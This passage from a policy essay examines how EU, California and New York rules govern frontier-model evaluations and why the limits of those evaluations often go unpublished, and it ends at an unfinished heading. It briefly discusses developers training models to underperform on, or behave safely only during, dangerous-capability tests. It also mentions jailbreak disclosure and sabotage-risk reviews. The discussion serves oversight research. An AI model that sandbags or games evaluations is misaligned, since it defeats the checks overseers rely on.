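The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allows this to check whether a developer is complying, if a request for documents has not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may first discuss the developer's internal tests with the company. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

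The European Commission adopted the final detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026 as an implementing regulation, which binds developers directly without national legislation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

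The regulation gives the Commission far more control than any outside evaluator has under a private contract. When the Commission requests access, it specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, so the developer can't learn the tests.

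The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It must take into account any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution, but many of the most experienced evaluators have worked with developers recently, and the Commission will have to decide how much that counts against them. A developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

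Uuk (2026) commented on the March draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. As Uuk had asked, the final text requires experts to declare their interests and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. Uuk also asked for evaluations to last as long as a model's complexity and risk required, an explicit right to test versions without safeguards, and a duty to publish summary findings, but the final text includes none of these.

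The lack of an explicit right to versions without safeguards may matter little, since employees often use such versions and the Commission can ask for the same access. The lack of a duty to publish is a bigger problem, because the Commission could examine a model more thoroughly than anyone outside the company ever has, and the public might not find out what it tested or found. The regulation protects business secrets and other confidential information, but it doesn't forbid publishing a summary that omits them.

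### California makes developers publish and follow their own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, an online copy of the law's section on publication, still shows the original wording.

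SB 53 itself defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Manipulation isn't on the list. The definition also seems to leave out cyberattacks in which a human hacker closely directs a model, which are one of the main dangers that developers test for.

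Under California's SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, describes them in a published framework and must then comply with it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The framework has to cover "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but a developer could lawfully write that it seldom uses them.

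A large developer also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer would meet the last requirement by stating that no third-party evaluators were involved, or by naming a testing firm without saying who chose its questions, how long it had or which version of the model it tested.

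Developers may make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This shows readers that something is missing. But the law requires only summaries, and developers don't have to explain details they leave out of a summary instead of redacting.

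California's attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes nothing, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. Making a company's own promises enforceable is a real gain, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague phrases like "may consider".

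Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to objections by removing provisions such as independent audits from 2030, public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models and a maximum penalty of $10 million.

### New York's version starts in January

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its phrase about third-party evaluators, and its redaction clause matches California's nearly word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

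New York adds some supervision by requiring large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

The New York State Senate's original version of the RAISE Act required developers to keep test records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", which would have helped anyone trying to check a published evaluation. The final law omits this requirement. It also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

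The new office can make rules, and the law specifically allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could probably use this power to make developers publish a scope statement for each evaluation, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power.

### When formal review begins

In the EU, formal regulatory review starts when the Commission uses its legal powers to demand documents or access to a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily block a model before release if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. But developers normally submit the Model Report on release day, so the Commission would usually need to get that evidence from another source.

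By then the developer has usually made every choice about its own evaluation, from the checkpoint to the threshold. The Commission can set a new scope and test the model again, though people may already be using it. Neither of the two state laws gives any authority that power.

In California, formal review starts with an incident report or a suspected violation. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and the attorney general can go to court, but SB 53 doesn't let either demand a model for testing. New York's office will hear from developers earlier, through registration, but the registration form covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law doesn't require developers to mention any tests on it.

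### A model that never leaves the company

Many of these duties apply once a company releases a model, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how EU and state rules and a proposed federal law treat such models. It finds that the rules are often unclear about whether internal use counts, and that companies judge for themselves when a model has changed enough to need another assessment. Officials may also not know that an internal model exists, because it doesn't attract the complaints, outside research and press coverage that a public product does.

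Their main example is a model that automates a company's own AI research. Suppose a large developer trains such a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to exceed both the EU and state thresholds. In January it assesses the model and finds the risk acceptable. In February it trains the model further on the company's code and lets it start training runs for other models. By March the model can do considerably more than the version the company assessed.

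In the EU, a developer may not owe the AI Office a Model Report for a model it hasn't placed on the market. The AI Act still ties the duties for general-purpose models to placing them on the market, according to a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) that includes the amendments of July 2026. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so even an evaluation under Article 92 might not cover such a model. Kwon and Casper note that the Act isn't entirely consistent, because its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use.

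The Code is meant to close the gap by requiring signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the developer decides which changes require another assessment, and it could treat each of February's changes as minor. The AI Office would see the developer's general framework and be told of any serious incident, but it would not get the model's test results. It might learn something about the model if the company also sells another one in the EU, since the report on that other model has to outline how more advanced models may differ.

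In California, the developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The developer would still have to cover internal use in its framework and send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The March summary might mention the new abilities, but the state would have no test data to check it against. The law also requires a developer to review its assessments before using a model "extensively internally", without defining "extensively". New York's law will work similarly, and its register will list the company but not the model.

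The developer in this example therefore doesn't have to give the EU a detailed report on the model, or publish a report specific to it in any of the three places. Some legal requirements still apply, and California receives more information about the model than the EU does. Some developers also do more than the law requires, as Anthropic does in its policy on riskier internal models.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to bring internal models within the rules. A law could apply to any model that does work the company relies on or that has access to sensitive systems. This would match the risk quite well, but officials would depend on the company to describe the model honestly. The law could instead apply once a model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation, which is easier to verify but could include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Since officials can't ask about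 a model they have never heard of, a short confidential register of large internal models would be a useful start under either approach.

### The rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | EU Code of Practice | EU Article 92 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding; power applies since August 2026 | Binding and in force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
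| Who names the risks | The Code fixes four; the developer identifies others | The Commission, for its own evaluation | The law, through its definition of catastrophic risk | The law, with the same definition |
| Who picks the tests | The developer | The Commission or its appointed experts | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | The Commission may appoint them | Optional; the developer summarises their involvement | Optional; the developer summarises their involvement |
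| What the authority must receive | The framework and a Model Report, with almost no redactions | The access it requests | Incident reports and confidential summaries on internal use | The same, plus registration details |
| What the public must receive | Summaries "as necessary" | No duty to publish findings | The framework and summaries of assessments; redactions allowed | The same, plus a list of registered developers |
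| When formal review begins | Only if the Commission uses its legal powers | When the Commission requests access, usually after release | After an incident or suspected violation | After an incident or suspected violation |
| Models used only inside the company | Risk assessment, but no Model Report | Possibly not covered | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries |

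## Why the limits of an evaluation go unpublished

Even under the new laws, the public mostly gets summaries, and developers and evaluators decide how much more to publish. They have six common reasons for leaving out an evaluation's limits. Most of these reasons justify keeping some things secret, but people can also use them to withhold much more.

Three kinds of detail may need protection: test items (the questions, tasks and attacks an evaluator uses), thresholds, and the model's internals. The facts of scope are which risks the evaluator tested for, which version of the model it used, how long it had for testing, and who made these choices.

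| Reason for secrecy | What would have to stay secret | Does it cover the plain facts of scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing could help attackers | Working attacks, dangerous answers, weaknesses nobody has fixed | Rarely |
| Developers could train on the tests or game them | Test items, and sometimes the scoring method | Not once the test is over |
| Model details are trade secrets | Weights, design, training methods and data | Not if the version has a neutral label |
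| A contract forbids it | Whatever the two sides agreed | Only if they chose to include them |
| Results could lead to lawsuits or lost sales | Anything unflattering | Yes, which is what is wrong with it |
| Nobody asked, or no format exists | Nothing | No |

### What an attacker could use

If an evaluator publishes a way around a model's safeguards, criminals can use it too. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sets out this security case in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper's "Access–Risk Matrix", which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, has a row for each kind of access an outside evaluator might get and a column for each thing that could go wrong, such as theft of the model. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that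 access. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

In the jailbreaks column, evaluation data and results are rated medium, on the grounds that they "reveal known vulnerabilities and defences". For example, a report might record that a filter misses requests for help with a cyberattack if the user splits them across several messages. A criminal who reads this no longer has to discover the trick, so a low rating would understate how much the report helps. But the criminal still has to send the messages to the model. Querying a model is rated high for jailbreaks, and anyone with an account can do it.

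A statement of scope would instead disclose, for example, that an outside firm spent eight days testing the released version's safeguards against cyberattack requests, and that the developer chose the requests. This reveals no vulnerability or defence, so the reason for the medium rating doesn't apply. The same row has a high rating for accidental exposure, but that rating concerns "sensitive findings and methodologies", which the statement doesn't contain either.

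The matrix is limited evidence about publishing because its ratings are for giving evaluators access, and the think tank describes them as indicative. Google also supported the project, which might raise a suspicion that the ratings exaggerate the danger of giving outsiders access. But Hurel and colleagues rated evaluation data and results as one of the two kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, so the matrix offers little support for a blanket refusal to publish.

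The one good reason to leave a limit unpublished is that publishing it would help attackers. If an evaluator reported that nobody had tested a model's filters in Welsh, attackers would know to try Welsh first. The evaluator can reasonably withhold that detail until someone has tested Welsh, while still disclosing that the evaluation covered only some languages.

Whether to publish thresholds is harder to decide. The US government classifies its benchmark for hacking ability, and a hostile state might learn from an exact pass mark what level of ability worries American officials. But a pass mark is much less useful without the test items, and the large developers already describe their own thresholds publicly.

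The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that participants in a discussion among government institutes saw a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous abilities easier to reproduce. What evaluators should share "remains an open question". That uncertainty concerns methods much more than dates and version names. Evaluators working in a dangerous field can still publish some of their work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published its own reports on pre-release assessments, including one on GPT-5.5.

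### Tests that developers can train on

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

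Developers can also game a test without seeing its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect official tests, and let the emission controls underperform outside them. Bucknall et al. suspect that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test procedure in detail.

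An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it wouldn't need software to detect the test. It might want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knew an evaluation's content could train its model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

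The risk of gaming is a strong reason to keep test items secret, and sometimes the scoring method. After an evaluation has finished, it doesn't justify hiding the risk area, the version tested or the number of days spent testing. The developer is the party with a motive to game the test, and it normally knows those facts already, so hiding them from everyone else doesn't prevent gaming.

### Trade secrets and the version number

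A developer may have good reason to limit what an evaluator sees and publishes. Training an advanced model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a competitor that obtained the weights would get the result for nothing. Bucknall and colleagues also list the model's design, its training methods and data, how it generates answers, and its safeguards as things to protect. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can help outsiders reconstruct part of it.

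The model version is the only basic fact about an evaluation's scope that comes close to a trade secret, because a precise technical description of it could reveal how the developer built or improved the model. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary label. If an evaluator tested "version K7" and the public product is "version K9", readers learn that the versions differ but not how either one works.

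Developers may also have a less respectable reason to be vague about which version was evaluated. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more useful one. A version label doesn't prevent this by itself, because the company could give both versions the same label, but it would then be making a false statement rather than leaving something out.

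Disclosing how much time evaluators had and who chose the tests reveals nothing about how a model works. Testing dates might reveal the planned release date, but they are no longer sensitive once the model is released.

### Contracts and consequences

A non-disclosure agreement can bind an evaluator, but it doesn't justify keeping the test's limits secret. If a developer insists on a clause covering the length of the test and then says the contract prevents disclosure, it is citing its own decision, which it could reverse by waiving the clause.

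Contracts can be much narrower. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to protect confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size, but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including concerns about the company's conduct during the review. METR disclosed most of its terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol despite a standard non-disclosure agreement. The contract terms that Hurel and colleagues recommend cover intellectual property, data destruction, security breaches and when an evaluator's access ends, but do not require secrecy about who chose the tests.

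Companies probably stay silent about the limits of their evaluations out of fear of the consequences more often than they admit, though this is hard to prove. A developer that writes "we did not test for loss of control" gives journalists a headline and perhaps a future plaintiff evidence. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may keep its training data private partly to defend itself against copyright claims.

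This reason applies fully to facts about an evaluation's scope, and just as well to any other unfavourable fact. It can justify a short delay to check a result for errors, or the removal of a private individual's name, but not leaving customers to assume that someone ran a test when nobody did.

Developers can fairly object to being the first to publish the gaps in their evaluations, because a company that does so may look worse than a rival that has larger gaps but doesn't disclose them. This is a reason to require the same disclosures from every developer, and the objection would be more credible coming from companies that supported such a requirement.

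### Nobody asked

Some limits go unpublished because nobody thought to include them. METR's report on GPT-5 did not specify exactly which version it had tested. When a reader raised this in an online comment, Sato replied for METR that it was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that the report should have said so. The version was not a secret, since OpenAI's system card was clearer on the point.

The lack of a standard format is now a weaker excuse for leaving an evaluation's limits unpublished. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to explain the context of a test, what they measured, how they did it and why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Institutes still disagree about how flexible a template should be, given how much evaluations vary, but evaluators can answer four short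 questions about risks, version, time and choice without waiting for agreement.

### When each side hides what the other needs

Secrets that deserve protection create a practical difficulty during testing. The developer wants to hide the model from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide the tests from the developer, but each needs something from the other. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it using sets.

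Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem if both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to hand over because of the harm it could do. The developer doesn't need to know the test questions, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The obvious way to get this is to watch what the evaluator does, but that also lets the developer see the questions.

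The current arrangement favours the developer because evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and have to trust that nobody records them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

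Some people object to evaluators hiding their tests. A developer that knows the method can help to improve it, and after an early evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have made the evaluation more effective if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but would prefer developers to give evaluators more information about the model. The evaluator might waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, which they consider acceptable for the sake of independence. Another objection is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body assess the evaluators, which would help only if people trusted that body.

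### Testing inside a sealed computer

Both sides could solve the mutual privacy problem by giving their secrets to a neutral intermediary, but they would have to agree on whom to trust, and the developer would have to give up some control. Engineers have tried to replace the intermediary with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

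Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 on a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in such an enclave. No model had processed the questions before. They came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, held the keys to the questions and judged the answers.

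1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
2. The enclave produces a signed "hash" of its software. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint: the same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. Both sides check that it matches the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
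4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided that software confirms that those parts can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

This was a considerable advance on a 2024 pilot, which used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data. But the method did not work fully as designed. AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of Gemini's software, because rewriting the software to allow this would have taken too much work. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that verified the enclave.

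An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the model's owner. Nothing suggests that Google looked, but the pilot is better evidence that the system can run a real test than that a suspicious evaluator could rely on it. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verification service would make a stronger demonstration.

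Larger models would also need many linked machines. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Another cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The versions Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer, because they assume the developer sees the whole audit.

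None of these methods requires keeping the scope secret. Trask and colleagues hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI, but they published the model's name, the source of the questions, the risk areas and who judged the answers.

### Redactions and people who can see behind them

A developer whose report contains a real secret can remove it and publish the rest. Anthropic's policy is to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason. Under the policy, possible reasons include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

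Readers can't check the stated reason for a redaction, so it helps if someone they trust has seen the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR saw the unredacted version and asked what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and the company.

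Anthropic had removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Overall, METR judged that publishing all five would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk. That judgment is reassuring about these redactions, and it is more convincing because METR also criticized some details.

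The same review made public a limit that Anthropic had disclosed to METR only in private. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Its staff did a basic check of those environments by hand, which largely satisfied METR. The failure rate reveals nothing about how the model works, so Anthropic seems to have had little reason not to publish it itself.

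Someone reviewing a developer's redactions can miss information the developer never wrote down. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of the other things it had shared privately. In its pilot with four companies, METR removed some interesting details that supported its main claims and did not mark each removal. It published a general assurance that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment of what was important and couldn't tell how many details it had removed.

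Anthropic requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and has redactions that remove something important for judging the risk. Anthropic's own leaders or trustees decide whether the redactions are that serious. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold as a company but that its newest model was below it, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet.

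### Publishing later

Delaying publication works well for information that only needs to stay secret for a while. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the company responsible and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for jailbreaks. An evaluator can also publish its test items when it retires a test, which lets outsiders check old results without spoiling new ones.

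Some trade secrets lose value quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two-year-old methods need eight times as much computing power as the newest ones for the same performance. A rival might still learn something from them, but much less than when they were new.

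A promise to publish an evaluation's limits "later" means little without a date or an event that triggers publication. Basic facts about the evaluation's scope should rarely be withheld past the model's release, because that is when people decide whether to rely on the evaluation.

### Committing to a plan without revealing it

Keeping the plan secret before a test also raises the worry that the evaluator or developer might change it after seeing the results. Scientists guard against this by pre-registering a study, which means recording its plan in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends pre-registering the harms that a red team will look for and the criteria for its decision. In March 2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding* described pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

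Publishing the plan in advance could let a developer prepare for the test. A cryptographic commitment avoids this by fixing the plan now and revealing it later. Suppose an evaluator has chosen five tests from the grid of 24 combinations described earlier.

1. The evaluator writes the five tests, the model's version and the threshold for concern into a file.
2. It adds a long random number, r.
3. It computes the hash of the plan and the number together: c = H(plan, r).
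4. Before testing begins, it publishes c and has an independent service record the date.
5. It runs the tests.
6. It publishes the plan and r. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it equals c.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a scheme must be "hiding", so that c reveals nothing about the plan, and "binding", so that nobody can feasibly find a second plan that fits the same c.

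The random number is needed to keep the plan secret. There are only 42,504 ways to choose five tests from 24. If the evaluator published the hash of the plan alone, a developer that knew the version and threshold could hash every possible plan in less than a second and see which one matched. Including a long random number in the file creates far too many possibilities to try.

The evaluator can make separate cryptographic commitments to the scope and the test items, then reveal the scope with the results and keep the items secret until it retires the test. A developer can commit to a model in a similar way, and further cryptography can show that the model it deploys is the one an auditor approved. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a process in which the developer sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest developer could first adjust the model to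 pass.

A commitment proves that the plan existed on a certain date and hasn't changed, but not that the plan was good or that anyone followed it. An evaluator could also commit to 20 plans and reveal only the one that produced the best result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tests of AI research agents by registering each audit beforehand and counting every audit that starts, including unfinished ones. For safety evaluations, a public register could number every commitment and set a date by which the evaluator must reveal the plan or explain why it can't.

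Pre-registering an evaluation plan doesn't require cryptography. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit to a report that discloses whether the developer pre-registered how it would interpret the results, either in public or with a credible third party. Leaving a dated copy with a trusted organisation would be enough, and most readers would find that easier to understand than a hash. But neither method can show whether the developer had already run the same tests privately before the plan was registered.

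## Checking a published report against the test that was run

Few evaluators register their plans in advance, so most readers have only the published report. For a major model, this report is usually a system card, in which the developer describes its tests and their results. Readers can't repeat the tests, but they can compare the report's claims with its account of how the evaluator ran each test.

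### Five checks

1. Find the exact checkpoint the evaluator tested and compare it with the version on sale. A shared name is not enough, because a developer may go on training a model without renaming it. Note whether the safeguards were on.
2. List the risks that the evaluator tested, then the ones it didn't. The developer's safety framework is a good source for the second list, and so are the four risks in the EU Code of Practice. It is best to use both, since a developer can shorten its own list.
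3. Look for the evaluator's access and time. For automated tests, the number of attempts and the computing budget may matter more than the number of days.
4. Find out who chose the evaluator, who paid and who could change the text.
5. Write down the report's main claim as one sentence, add the conditions from the first four checks, and see whether you still believe it.

Most problems show up in the last check. Suppose a developer claims its model "cannot carry out cyberattacks". With the test conditions added, the claim might become "an early checkpoint, with its filters on, failed 20 hacking tasks that the developer had picked, in one attempt each". The second version may be enough for a company that wants the model to summarise invoices, but it is not enough for an official deciding whether the model could help a hostile state.

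When an answer is missing, the right entry is "not stated". An omission is weak evidence both for the worst explanation and for the assumption that a competent evaluator did the obvious thing. For example, METR left the exact version out of its GPT-5 report by oversight, and OpenAI had already published it.

Readers should also work out whether each test condition made success more or less likely. Switching off safeguards, allowing many attempts and removing defenders all make it easier for a model to succeed at an attack. If the model still fails, these conditions make the finding more reassuring, even if the report lists them as limitations. If it succeeds, the result shows what the model can do under favourable conditions, but not whether it would succeed under ordinary ones. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, because a model may fail only because the tester put little effort into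 getting it to succeed.

### What 20 reports left out

These checks work only if reports contain the information they need. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues examined how often reports do. They reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and auditing to see what researchers thought a report should include, and refined the result through interviews with 10 experts. This produced a template, the "audit card", which an evaluator can publish separately or include in a system card. It has three principles that apply to the whole evaluation and six features that describe particular parts of it.

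They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. For each part of the card, a report got 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

| Part of the audit card | What the report should explain | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: justifications | Why the evaluator chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
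| Principle: assumptions | What has to be true for the test to bear on real life | 0.56 |
| Principle: limitations | What restricts the findings | 1.30 |
| Feature: who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Feature: what | The system, the goal, the type of evaluation and when the results expire | 1.25 |
| Feature: how | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Feature: access and resources | How much of the system the evaluators could use, with what computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
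| Feature: integrity | How someone selected and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Feature: review and communication | Who checked the work, and how readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

The overall average was 0.86. (The individual scores in the study's table give 0.60 for assumptions instead of 0.56, a discrepancy too small to affect anything.)

A reader could usually find out what the evaluators tested, but seldom the terms under which they tested it. Only seven of the 20 reports had anything on access and resources, and none covered it comprehensively. Only three of the 20 (0.15) had anything on integrity. Actual disclosure was even worse than that figure, because those three reports tended to describe the contracts of people in a human comparison group rather than those of the evaluation team.

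All three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on integrity, although independence is the main thing an outside evaluator offers. These evaluators may have had nothing embarrassing to hide. Evaluators told Staufer and colleagues that writers omit such details because they lack time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

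Of the 25 papers in the literature review, 23 made assumptions central to their argument, more than for any other item on the card. Researchers agreed that an evaluator should explain why a test bears on the real world, yet eight of the 20 reports did not mention these assumptions and none covered them fully.

None of the reports gave "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should stop relying on the results. These changes could include further training, a new component or a different use of the model.

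The rules of the time did little to help, since only two of 21 laws, policies and other governance documents called for reports to describe evaluators' access and resources, and only eight called for any information on integrity. One of the two was the EU's AI Act, which the study considered together with a draft of its Code of Practice.

### What the scores can't show

Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report described the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. An evaluator who wrote "nobody reviewed this report, for the following reasons" could earn a 2 for review. An excellent evaluation with a two-page write-up would have scored badly. The researchers also had no way to check the descriptions against what happened in the laboratory, so the scores don't show whether the descriptions were true.

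The scale is also coarse, since a score of 1 can mean a single vague sentence or several useful ones. The average gives the nine parts equal weight, which suits a general survey but not a reader with a particular concern. Apollo's report averaged 1.22, one of the highest figures in the study, with full marks for its justifications, limitations, subject, methods and review. It scored zero for who the evaluators were, what access they had and how they were chosen and paid. A reader concerned about Apollo's independence would learn more from these separate scores than from the average.

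Scores also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication, so a developer's score on one report is a poor predictor of its score on the next.

The sample ends in February 2025 and was chosen for its focus on frontier systems, not at random. Some practice has improved since then. METR's note on the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June 2026 would probably have scored well on both access and integrity. Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring on reports from 2026, so it is hard to tell how typical the note is.

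Writing a fuller report also takes time from evaluators who may have only a few days with a model, and Staufer and colleagues accept that this could leave less time for testing. The two parts with the lowest scores should add little work, because an evaluator already knows who hired it and how long it had.

### Newer surveys

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the nearest thing to a regular check on developers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023, scoring companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition, found that the average score had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier.

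That large fall does not necessarily mean companies became that much more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. The team also scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. An average can drop because the indicators got harder or because lower-scoring companies were added, and both happened here. A fair comparison would apply one year's indicators to the same companies in both years.

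How the index team collected information could also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that fills in its own report can supply facts it never published before, whereas the team has to work with what it can find. The index covered OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are old by now.

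The index's total score is little help with the five checks because the index covers much more than evaluations, including how companies acquire their training data. A company could gain points for describing its data without disclosing who chose its evaluators.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent and covers 13 organisations, but it is about what happens after a model's release. Partnership on AI found uneven progress in publishing this information. It also observed that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct disclosures to private channels, as the EU's Code of Practice does with its Model Reports. None of these surveys replaces the audit card scores, and readers interested in a particular model still have to read the documents.

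### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

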